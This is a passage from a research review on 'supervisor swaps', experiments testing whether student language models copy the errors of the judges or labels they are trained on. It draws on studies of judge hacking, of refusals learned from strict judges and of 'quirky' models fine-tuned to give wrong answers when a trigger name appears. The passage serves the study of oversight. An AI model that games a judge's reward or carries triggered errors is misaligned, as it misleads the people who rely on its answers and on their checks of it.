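The contrast works without a truth-trained student, but it can't show how far each student is from what it could have achieved. Suppose that, in the first invented example, a copy trained on correct labels gets 18% of the J-only items and 8% of the K-only items wrong. The extra errors of the other two students are then:

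| | J-only items | K-only items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J's student | +32 points | +4 points |
| K's student | +4 points | +26 points |

Each student is 4 points worse than the truth-trained student even where its own supervisor is right, which seems to be a general effect of learning from poorer labels. Since this gap is the same for both students, it is reasonable to attribute the remaining 28 and 22 points to J's errors and K's errors respectively.

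A truth-trained student also makes the "both" cell usable. If J's and K's students each get 60% of those items wrong and the truth-trained student gets 35% wrong, J's and K's students each have 25 percentage points of extra error that a swap could not detect. This extra error might come from errors that the supervisors share, although poor labels in general could also contribute.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how such a baseline can change the conclusion. Wang trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school maths problems, using a judge's score as the reward. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained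 only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 5.9. It may have been unable to improve under any reward in so short a training run, so its flat accuracy under the judges is not evidence against them.

The student's own results before training are a weaker baseline. In *HuluOPD*, the teacher also got wrong 38% of the items one student missed before training, and 64% of those it missed afterwards. Part of that rise would occur without copying. If the student began with 100 errors, and good teaching left the 38 shared ones but cut the other 62 to 21, the shared ones would make up 38 of 59 errors, which is also 64%. The students did lose some accuracy on items the teacher got wrong, so they probably copied some errors, but the change from 38% to 64% is a poor measure of how many.

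### Error rates near 0% or 100%

The derivation assumes that a supervisor's errors add the same number of percentage points to the student's error rate however hard the items are. That can't hold near the ends of the scale. If a student would get 95% of some items wrong anyway, its supervisor's errors can add at most 5 points.

The same problem can produce a contrast even when the students' errors don't follow their supervisors'. Suppose J's student again gets 50% of the J-only items and 12% of the K-only items wrong, and K's student gets 22% and 4% wrong. The contrast is 38 − 18 = 20 points. But J's student is worse on both sets of items. Its odds of erring (the chance of an error divided by the chance of a right answer) are about 3.5 times those of K's student on J-only items and 3.3 times on K-only items. A general weakness that multiplies the odds by a constant factor would explain nearly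 all of the contrast. It adds more points on the J-only items only because they are harder, and the same factor raises a 22% error rate by more points than a 4% one.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulated example in which the effects of two causes add exactly on a logarithmic scale. Analyzing the data on that scale shows no interaction, but analyzing the same data on the original scale shows a significant one. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear, and notes that an interaction that reverses the direction of the effect is not removable.

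The first invented example has such a reversal. J's student has a higher error rate than K's on J-only items (50% against 22%) and a lower one on K-only items (12% against 34%). A general weakness in either student could not produce this reversal, whatever scale is used to compare the error rates. Researchers should therefore report all four error rates and check for a reversal, because a positive contrast can occur with or without one.

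Making the two cells equally hard also helps. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) found that, for differences of differences in general, the choice of scale stops mattering under conditions close to random assignment. In a swap, researchers can randomly assign supervisors to students, but usually not errors to items. They can get closer by matching each J-only item with a K-only item on which truth-trained students err about as often. If both cells are equally hard, a general weakness raises the error rate equally in both, and the contrast stays at zero on every scale.

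### Unequal accuracy and strictness

The most obvious cause of a general weakness in a student is a less accurate supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues' two pretrained teachers were also their two strongest. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of teacher strength, they combined three runs of a model without pretraining into a teacher about as strong as one of the pretrained teachers. The students of these two teachers performed about equally well, so pretraining seems to have helped mainly by making the teacher stronger.

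*Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that equally accurate supervisors can differ in value to a student, so it is safer to check the students directly. If the students have similar error rates on items that both supervisors get right, a difference in general quality is less likely to explain the contrast.

Strictness needs the same care when a judge accepts or rejects answers by a threshold. If a judge accepts a share A of all answers, and a larger share R of all answers is right, it must reject at least 1 − A/R of the right answers, however accurate it is. Yue and Vance call these forced rejections. One of their students gave right answers 83% of the time before training. A judge that accepts half of that student's answers must reject at least 40% of the right ones, and one that accepts 35% must reject at least 58%.

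Two judges with different thresholds could have very different false rejections even if they ranked all answers identically. The stricter judge's blind spot would contain the other's, so the more lenient judge would have no private blind spot. Yue and Vance avoid this by setting the thresholds so that all judges accept the same share of answers. They also train baseline students on the answer key with some right answers rejected at random, and compare each judge's student with baseline students that decline to answer about as often. Any remaining difference comes from which answers the judge rejects, because the baseline already includes the effect of strict grading.

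A difference in leniency can even produce the same reversal. Suppose J's errors are all false acceptances and K's are all false rejections, so the J-only items are all wrong answers and the K-only items are all right ones. If J's student learns only to say "right" a little more often on everything, it will do worse than K's student on J-only items and better on K-only items. It will have learned J's leniency without learning which topics or kinds of answer J misjudges.

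Such general leanings are common in language models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compared 1,348 models on 5,761 questions and found that models with similar total scores often succeeded on different questions, depending partly on whether the correct answer was, for instance, "Yes" or "No". In a swap, the solution is to calculate the contrast separately for false acceptances and false rejections. All items in each calculation then have the same correct verdict, so a general leaning toward "right" raises or lowers a student's error rate in both cells.

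### Test items close to training items

If a test question nearly repeats a training question, the student may only have memorized one verdict. Suppose J rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic during training. If J's student later refuses to name the capital of the Roman Empire, it may have learned only to avoid the answer "Rome" rather than J's wider habits.

In one of Yue and Vance's three question sets, 324 of the 750 test questions shared an answer with a training question or had very similar wording. Removing them reduced the contrast on that set from 39 points to 28, but the contrast over all three sets fell only from 23 to 21. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on these questions, though ignoring the overlap would have overstated the effect on that one set. Reporting both figures is sensible, because excluding every similar question would also remove some cases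 where a student had learned a real pattern.

Similar test items also make a result look more precise than it is. Thirty questions about capitals aren't thirty independent pieces of evidence if the student treats them all alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating uncertainty by group when questions are related.

### Few training runs

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because this removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that averaging several predictions per question lets researchers detect differences several times smaller. A swap can use both methods. With 170 items in each private blind spot and one run per supervisor, the 50-point contrast in the first example would have a standard error of at most about 7 points from the choice of items, provided the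 items are unrelated.

That figure leaves out how much a student changes from one training run to the next. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this by repeating the same training recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. The variation between runs was about twice what an ordinary error bar covers. Differences between judged students can be even larger. In Yue and Vance's study, five runs of one student under the same judge and threshold refused to name between 10% and 68% of the capitals of former states that the student had known.

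A researcher can measure this noise with a mock swap, training two students under supervisor J with different seeds and treating one as if it had trained under supervisor K. Any contrast between the two is due to chance, since they had the same supervisor. The contrast from a real swap should be clearly larger than the contrasts from mock swaps.

A few repeats give only a rough answer. Suppose three repeats of the whole swap produce contrasts of 40, 50 and 60 points. The mean is 50 and its standard error is 10/√3 = 5.8. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 25 to 75 points. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same multiplier for its own three seeds. The more familiar multiplier of 1.96 is for large samples and would give too narrow an interval here, from 39 to 61 points.

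Yue and Vance compare small sets of runs with an exact permutation test, which calculates the result for every possible way of assigning the runs to the two groups. With three runs per supervisor, there are only 20 assignments, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/20 = 0.05, even if every student of J scores above every student of K. With four runs each, there are 70 assignments and the minimum is 0.014.

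### Pairs that share a supervisor

Four supervisors form six pairs, and each supervisor belongs to three of them. If one of J's students turns out unusually badly, all three contrasts involving J may change. Treating the six contrasts as independent would count that one student's result three times.

Researchers who study relations between countries have the same problem, because a new leader in one country can alter its relations with every other. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) reanalysed six years of such studies in one journal. The standard errors of the main results were about twice as large as the published ones when the analysis allowed for pairs that share a country. Two-thirds of the statistically significant results remained significant, so such data are still useful after the correction. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) provides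 a way to calculate the corrected standard errors.

Wang's study has a similar structure, with 12 combinations of judge and student. Wang wanted to know whether the judge itself or the capability gap between judge and student determines how quickly a student learns to get wrong answers accepted, but the data could not formally separate the two. Wang also describes the reported intervals as optimistic because the combinations share judges and students.

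Another option is to shuffle the supervisors' names and recalculate the contrast each time, as Yue and Vance do within each combination of student and question set. This tests whether the match between students and their own supervisors matters. It doesn't add supervisors, so results from four may still not hold for a fifth.

### A regression with a term for each item

With several supervisors, a single regression can use all the data at once. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) offers a template. It compares 72 separately trained language models and gives each test item and each training run its own term. Adapted to a supervisor swap, the model is:

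log odds that run r errs on item i = m + aᵢ + bᵣ + βWᵣᵢ

Here, m is the overall level, aᵢ is the item's difficulty, and bᵣ is the run's general weakness. W is 1 if the run's own supervisor gets the item wrong and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far the student's errors follow the supervisor's. The equation also covers truth-trained students, for whom W is 0 on every item.

Working in log odds largely avoids the problem at the ends of the scale. In the first invented example, the effects of 28 and 22 points correspond to increases in log odds of 1.27 and 1.33. They look different in percentage points only because the two sets of items differ in difficulty. A single β of about 1.3 describes both, so a supervisor's error multiplies the student's odds of erring by about 3.7. In the misleading example, where J's student was worse in both cells, bᵣ would account for nearly all of the difference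 and β would be close to zero.

The regression also uses items that a comparison of pairs would discard. If two of four supervisors get an item wrong, their students can be compared with the students of the other two. But each item usually has only a handful of answers, one per run, so hundreds of freely estimated item terms would fit the noise. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across many languages and benchmarks, has a similar shortage of data and treats such terms as random effects, which pulls poorly supported estimates toward zero.

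*DEPART* also leaves out the most detailed interaction because there is only one observation for each combination, so that term couldn't be separated from noise. For the same reason, a swap with one run per supervisor can't show whether a particular item is especially sensitive to J, only the average effect over the items that J gets wrong. The regression still assumes that a generally weaker student is weaker by the same factor on easy and hard items. If poor labels do most of their damage on moderately hard questions, and a supervisor's errors are concentrated there, β will include some of that damage unless researchers let the effect of label quality vary with the difficulty measured by truth-trained students.

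## How are supervisors with different blind spots made?

A swap needs two supervisors that are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different examples. Researchers can look for such a pair among existing models, whose blind spots are natural, meaning nobody planned them. They can also construct blind spots by withholding information from a judge, training errors into a model, or writing the labels by rule. Natural blind spots are closer to those of real supervisors, but researchers can't design them.

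### Models from different developers

Two models from different companies have different training data, so one might expect them to make different mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor way to check this, because two accurate models agree on most examples even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this chance agreement. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

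k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if the models erred independently, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for accuracies p and q. Supervisors C and L from the invented case are both right on 630 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 30, so the observed share is 0.66. The expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so k is about −0.06, which means their errors overlap slightly less than independent errors would.

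Unlike error consistency, Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts two different wrong options as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Two models that put 49% and 51% on the same option therefore don't count as complete opposites. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA gives the same value as error consistency.

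The measure also shows why shared errors weaken a swap. If both supervisors have accuracy p, exactly one is wrong on a fraction (1 − k) × 2p(1 − p) of the examples, and each private blind spot is half that size. The table applies this to 1,000 questions and two supervisors with 80% accuracy. The last column uses the error rates from the earlier example with a 50-point contrast and covers only the variation from the choice of questions.

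| k | Questions in each private blind spot | Verdicts that differ | Standard error of the contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 160 | 320 | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 80 | 160 | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 32 | 64 | 15 points |

Shared errors leave fewer test items on which to compare the students, and they make the students more alike, because the students learned from nearly the same labels. High accuracy has a similar effect. Two supervisors that are 95% accurate have private blind spots of only about 48 questions each, even if their errors are independent.

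Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did accurate models from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

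Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, natural pairs will become less useful for swaps as supervisors improve.

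Suitable pairs may still exist, because errors that many models share are rarely shared by all of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A researcher with many candidates can therefore usually find one that avoids a given mistake. But that candidate may just be the most accurate model, and most of its blind spot could then fall within the other supervisor's. Yue and Vance's judges came from four developers and still mostly rejected the same right answers.

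Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to shortlist pairs of supervisors. They asked 38 models the same open-ended questions and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, which indicates how many patterns of wording the two share. The pairs with the least in common had about half as much overlap in their errors on other tests, after correcting for chance, as the pairs with the most in common (0.086 against 0.167). After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in wording and error overlap was only −0.22, which is too weak to replace a direct comparison of the supervisors' errors.

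### Similarity between supervisor and student

A supervisor's similarity to the student also matters. Goel and colleagues trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters under supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects that gap, though similarity still predicts some of the gain.

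The students began at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average, compared with 11.2 points for truth-trained students. Goel and colleagues also divided the test examples by whether the supervisor and the truth-trained student were right:

- Where the supervisor was wrong and the truth-trained student right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time.
- Where the supervisor was right and the truth-trained student wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time.

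They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge that passed from the supervisor to the student. Some of it is probably chance, because two students trained on identical labels would also differ on borderline examples. Training a second student on the true labels would show how much is due to chance.

This suggests that the two supervisors in a swap should be about equally similar to the untrained student. If J is a smaller model from the student's own family and K comes from another developer, J's student may gain less from training and be weaker overall, even if J and K are equally accurate. Goel and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, because no one has a good way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable. Constructed blind spots partly avoid this problem by starting from a single model.

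### Withholding information from a judge

A judge can't detect that an answer contradicts a document it wasn't given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used this to compare two copies of a judge with the same model, instructions and scoring. The blind copy was given an answer without the material the answer was supposed to follow, and the informed copy was given both.

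In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. The blind judge found nothing wrong with the reply in three attempts. The informed judge rejected it because one of the passages gave a price range per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims rejected and the share of good claims accepted. Guessing scores 0.5. Blind judges, which did not see the document, scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and informed judges, which did, scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the blind scores differed little. Most of the blind judges' errors came from the missing document,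 as a constructed blind spot requires.

The two copies are not equally accurate, however, and their blind spots are close to nested. On 400 answers containing 562 errors marked by people, the informed judge found 173 errors that the blind one missed, and the blind judge found 25 that the informed one missed. These errors are the judges' private blind spots for false acceptance, and 25 is a small number for a contrast. Even the 173 depends on the method of matching complaints to marked errors, which here was a small model that decided whether each complaint identified the error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the blind judge found 95% of the errors and the informed judge 92%, partly because the blind judge quoted so much of each answer.

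The judges also differ in strictness. On sentences from news summaries, the blind judge rejected 80% of the correct sentences and the informed judge rejected 31%. The informed judge also accepted more of the wrong sentences, 16% compared with 7%. Of all 632 sentences (320 wrong and 312 correct), the blind judge accepted about 13% and the informed judge about 42%, so a student might learn from the blind judge only that most sentences are bad.

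Withholding different information from each copy would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give one copy the reference documents for law but not chemistry, and the other copy the reverse. If the documents help equally in both subjects, the copies will be about equally accurate and strict, and each will have a blind spot the other lacks. This works only if the documents improve accuracy enough. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on summaries of long documents, supplying the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, so withholding it would create almost no blind spot.

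Replacing the withheld document with an unrelated one of the same length controls for prompt length but introduces errors of its own. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the judge made 12.4 false complaints per correct answer without a source and 20.9 with the wrong source.

Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers in response to these verdicts, but did not train a student on them. The answers had to meet requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit, and initially met 84% of them. After one revision based on reports from a judge that was not given the requirements, they met 70%. When models were only told to revise, their answers met 87%. The blind judge's reports led the models to break 331 requirements they had met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of these and had not mentioned the other 146, so a judge's errors can do damage outside its blind spot as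 well as within it.

### Training the errors in

Researchers can also train a model to be wrong in a particular way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They built 12 sets of true-or-false questions and trained eight base models on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

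Bob's errors follow rules that are meant to resemble plausible mistakes:

- **Addition:** Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.
- **Capitals:** Bob accepts a city as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there.
- **Hemispheres:** Bob says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.
- **Authors:** Bob accepts an author if the first name is right.

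The capitals rule produces both kinds of error. Bob would falsely reject Albany as the capital of New York State and falsely accept New York City.

Mallen and colleagues used quirky models to test whether the truth can be recovered from a model's internal activations when its answers are wrong, and *MechELK* (2026) still uses them for this. Mallen and colleagues found that it usually can, so Bob's errors don't come from ignorance. That makes little difference to a student that sees only Bob's verdicts.

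The same weights produce both Alice's and Bob's verdicts, so changing the name in the supervisor's prompt changes the supervisor without changing the underlying model. Alice and Bob are still a poor pair for a swap, because Alice answers as correctly as the model can and so has almost no blind spot of her own. Researchers would need another name with a different rule, such as a "Carol" who is right about addition but wrong about hemispheres. They should also leave the names out of the student's prompts, or the student could learn which name goes with which errors.

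Training doesn't always produce the intended errors. Mallen and colleagues tested how well the last layer of the models distinguished true from false statements on hard questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For squaring numbers, the score was 0.82 for Alice and 0.26 for Bob, which is worse than guessing and means that Bob had learned his rule. For capitals, the scores were 0.93 and 0.89, and for authors both were 0.64. The models had difficulty learning those two rules, so it would have been wrong to assume that Bob had the planned blind spot on those tasks.

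A gentler approach is to leave a topic out of each supervisor's training, which could be chemistry for one and law for the other. This is closer to how a real supervisor becomes weak in a subject, but the base model may already know the subject from pretraining. If it doesn't, the supervisor's errors may be random and so of little use for a swap.

### Writing the labels by rule

A student needs only labels, so researchers can do without a supervisor model. They start from the correct labels and change some according to a rule. Yue and Vance used graders of this kind, including hand-edited copies of a judge's verdicts.

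Using rules as supervisors gives complete control over their errors. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposed answers are right. Rule J rejects 100 right chemistry answers and accepts 100 wrong ones, and rule K does the same in law. Each rule is 80% accurate and accepts 500 answers. The rules share no errors, so each has a private blind spot of 200 questions. Natural supervisors with the same accuracy and independent errors would each have a private blind spot of 160.

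The methods differ in what they control:

| Method | What researchers control | What remains uncontrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different developers | The choice of models | Overlap of errors, accuracy, strictness, similarity to the student |
| Withheld information | The underlying model and what it sees | Accuracy and strictness, and whether the judge makes use of the information |
| Trained-in errors | The underlying model and the intended rule | Whether the model learns the rule, and side effects on other questions |
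| Labels by rule | Every label | How closely the errors resemble those of a real supervisor |

It is unclear whether constructed errors are easier or harder for a student to learn than natural ones. A simple rule is easier to learn than a real model's complicated pattern of errors, but a rule can mislabel easy questions, where a capable student strongly favors the right answer. Natural errors fall more often on hard questions, where the student may not strongly favor any answer.

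The two kinds of supervisor are therefore most useful together. A swap with a simple rule tests whether the experiment can detect copied errors. If that swap shows no contrast, a null result with natural supervisors is little evidence that students don't copy errors. If it shows a large contrast, researchers still need natural supervisors to learn how much students copy in practice.

### Checks before training

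Training usually takes the most resources in a swap, and researchers can find many of the problems above before training by having both supervisors judge a sample of questions with known answers. They should count false acceptances and false rejections separately in each private blind spot. Two supervisors may have 170 private errors each, but if only 20 of one supervisor's are false acceptances, that is too few for a separate contrast. Selecting only confident errors may not reduce the overlap between the supervisors' errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison on 46 difficult science questions, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently.

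If the supervisors will score the student's own answers, researchers should compare the supervisors' accuracy and strictness on those answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the small Qwen model did worse on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 41% to the Llama model's 51%. Two judges that are equally strict with other models' answers may therefore differ in how strictly they mark this student's.

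The student must also be able to tell from its input which kinds of examples are affected. Researchers can test this by taking the questions that exactly one supervisor gets wrong and training a simple classifier to predict which supervisor it was. The classifier should see only what the student will see and be tested on new questions. If each supervisor accounts for half of these questions, guessing is right half the time. Predicting J's errors alone would be less informative, since a classifier could do that just by recognizing hard questions.

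Of supervisor C's 170 private errors, 135 are in chemistry, and 135 of L's are in law. A classifier that uses only the subject would be right 79% of the time. A student that also used only the subject would err more often on all questions in its supervisor's weak subject, including the ones its supervisor gets right. If this added 20 points to its error rate in that subject, the contrast would be about 24 points, compared with 40 if the students could identify their supervisors' exact errors. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the contrast should be near zero.

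## Do a student's errors move when it is trained under a different judge?

Yue and Vance ran the largest swap so far and found that one kind of error moved when the judge changed. When two judges rejected different right answers, each judge's student was more likely to stop giving the ones its own judge rejected. The wrong answers that a judge accepted had much less effect on how its student answered new questions.

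### Two students and five judges

Yue and Vance trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and about 750 other questions for testing.

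The 814 runs used five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, each from a different developer, along with an answer key, a much stronger judge and graders whose errors Yue and Vance placed by hand. Most results come from four of the five: Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. These four saw the question and the student's answer but no reference answer.

At the default threshold of 0.5, these four judges accepted 62% to 87% of the untrained students' PopQA answers, including 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. Students trained under them seldom learned to decline. Llama got 18 of every 100 new PopQA questions wrong when trained under the Qwen judge, compared with 11 under the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained student's answers. They also tried a "key-matched" setting, where a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

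The main error they measured is a refusal, which here means saying "I don't know" to a new question that the student answered correctly before training. If the judge would reject the right answer to that question, the student has adopted the judge's error, a false rejection.

These judges are not clearly weaker than the students, since they are about the same size or larger and can correctly answer many of the questions on which they reject right answers. Yue and Vance found that the Qwen judge, when asked directly, correctly answered 67% to 81% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had rejected a right answer at the 35% setting. The experiment therefore tests whether errors follow a supervisor, but not whether they follow a supervisor less capable than its student.

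### The contrast at each level of strictness

The swap contrast here compares refusals on right answers that only one of two judges rejects. The table gives it in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Default threshold | 50% accepted | 35% accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both students, all questions | 3 (0 to 5) | 15 (11 to 19) | 23 (20 to 27) |
| Qwen student | 0 (−4 to 4) | 12 (6 to 17) | 21 (15 to 27) |
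| Llama student | 5 (1 to 8) | 18 (12 to 24) | 26 (21 to 31) |
| PopQA | −1 (−7 to 3) | 24 (17 to 30) | 39 (31 to 46) |
| TriviaQA | 6 (3 to 8) | Too few runs | 23 (17 to 28) |
| NQ-open | 3 (−2 to 8) | 6 (2 to 10) | 15 (9 to 21) |
| Pairs of judges with a positive contrast | 19 of 31 | 21 of 24 | 43 of 44 |

The contrast counts the effect once for each student, so a contrast of 23 points means a judge's private rejections raised its own student's refusals by 11 or 12 points on average. The 44 pairs are not independent because they reuse the same five judges.

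Llama declined at most 4% of new PopQA questions when trained under three of the four judges, so there were few refusals that could change. The small contrast at the default threshold therefore doesn't show that students ignore lenient judges, and the increase from 3 to 23 points may partly reflect this low refusal rate.

Question difficulty explains little of the contrast. It fell only from 23 points to 21 when Yue and Vance adjusted for the student's confidence in each answer and other predictors of whether the answer was right, none of which used the judge.

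The type of question explains more of the contrast. PopQA groups its questions by what they ask for, such as a capital, a father or a genre. After Yue and Vance removed each type's average refusal rate, 12 of 32 points remained for the Qwen student and 23 of 46 for Llama. So about half of the PopQA contrast for Llama, and more than half for Qwen, comes from students refusing whole types of question more often. The rest comes from differences within a type.

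A strict judge changes which answers a student refuses more than how many it refuses. At the 35% setting, students trained under the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions. Students trained on an answer key with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall refusal rate. A developer who monitored only accuracy and the number of refusals would see almost no difference between the two groups.

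### Copied and scrambled verdicts

A judge scores new answers throughout training, so something other than its pattern of rejections could affect the student. To isolate the pattern, Yue and Vance replaced the Mistral judge with a grader that used a fixed list of questions. It rejected right answers on exactly the training questions where the Mistral judge had rejected the student's answer, and it accepted wrong answers at random, at the Mistral judge's rate. A scrambled version rejected right answers on an equal number of arbitrarily chosen questions.

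The gap in refusal rates between new questions that the Mistral judge would reject and questions it would accept was larger for students of the copied list than for students of the scrambled list, by 50 points for Llama (interval 28 to 74) and 13 points for Qwen (−1 to 24). Every student of the copied list had a larger gap than every student of the scrambled one (p = 0.014 and 0.029 for the two comparisons). The effects of the copied list and the live judge differed by at most about 6 points. Choosing which training questions have their right answers rejected is therefore enough to produce the refusals.

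### Twelve verdicts on former capitals

The clearest case involves capitals of states that no longer exist. The PopQA training set had 17 such questions, and the untrained students answered 12 of them correctly. At the 35% setting, each of the four judges rejected between 7 and 12 of those answers. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because its threshold for Llama was 98%.

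To see what students learned from this, Yue and Vance wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training under the four judges at the 35% setting, it refused questions about 89% to 98% of the former capitals it had known, but only 1% to 6% of the present-day ones. The Qwen student refused questions about 53% to 82% of the former capitals it had known.

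They then took the list copied from the Mistral judge and changed only its verdicts on the twelve right answers. The table shows the share of known former capitals that students refused, with the two individual runs in brackets:

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama student | Qwen student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% (9, 54) | 15% (12, 17) |
| 4 | 85% (79, 91) | 41% (34, 48) |
| 8 | 91% (89, 93) | 81% (78, 83) |
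| 12 | 97% (95, 98) | 76% (67, 85) |

These graders' blind spots are nested, but the graders differ on at most 12 of 750 training questions. The students declined about equally often overall and kept nearly all the present-day capitals in every row, so a general loss of quality can't explain the difference.

The same thing happened with a much more lenient grader. Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched setting and again changed only the twelve verdicts. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them, with three runs each. Llama refused only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions either way.

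Which answers a grader rejects matters more than how many it rejects. One grader rejected whole types of question but no capitals, and its students refused at most 2% of former capitals but about 70% of ordinary questions. The grader with the scrambled list rejected most of the twelve answers, but also at least half of the other capitals in the training set. Llama, trained under that grader, refused 95% of former capitals and 60% of present-day ones. A student seems to single out former states only if the grader rejects their capitals and accepts most other capitals.

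As with former capitals, the judges rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", so Yue and Vance tested their students on new PopQA questions of this type. After training under the judges at the 35% setting, Llama refused 83% of the answers it had been sure of, compared with 42% after training on equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At Llama's key-matched setting, however, the judges' students refused only 1 point more of these answers than students trained on random rejections did (interval −7 to 6).

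The students still knew the capitals. Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar replies while the trained students were answering, forcing the students to name a capital. At the 35% setting, Llama then correctly named 95% of the former capitals it had refused to name, and the Qwen student correctly named 90% of those it had refused. The judges had changed whether the students answered, but withholding a known answer does not by itself show intent.

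### Students that go further than their judge

A student does not reproduce its judge's rejections one by one. The table compares the share of known capitals that each judge would reject at the 35% setting with the share that its student refused:

| Judge | Llama, former states | Llama, present-day states | Qwen student, former states | Qwen student, present-day states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
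| Qwen | 87% → 98% | 14% → 1% | 87% → 82% | 16% → 4% |
| Mistral | 86% → 94% | 9% → 6% | 79% → 64% | 8% → 5% |
| Gemma | 63% → 91% | 12% → 1% | 55% → 56% | 14% → 3% |
| OLMo | 84% → 89% | 46% → 5% | 72% → 53% | 35% → 5% |

The Llama student separated former capitals from present-day ones more sharply than its judge did, coming close to a rule. It refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted, and it usually gave the present-day capitals that its judge would have rejected. The Qwen student was less extreme on former capitals, but it still refused 31% to 58% of those its judge would have accepted.

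The reward may explain part of this. A student might recognize that a question is about a former state but be unable to predict which of these capitals the judge accepts. If the judge accepts fewer than half of them, the student gets more reward by declining all such questions. Consistent with this, refusals of a question type rose by 39 points when the judge rejected 80% of the right answers to it, but by only 10 points when the judge rejected 50%.

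The large effect of four rejections may have a similar cause. The students did not get the other five former-state questions right, and the Mistral judge accepted at most 2% of wrong answers, so about 9 of the 17 questions, slightly more than half, would have gone unrewarded. But this explanation is incomplete, because a rule based on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges. At the 35% setting, the rule predicted them less accurately than assuming the same average for every judge.

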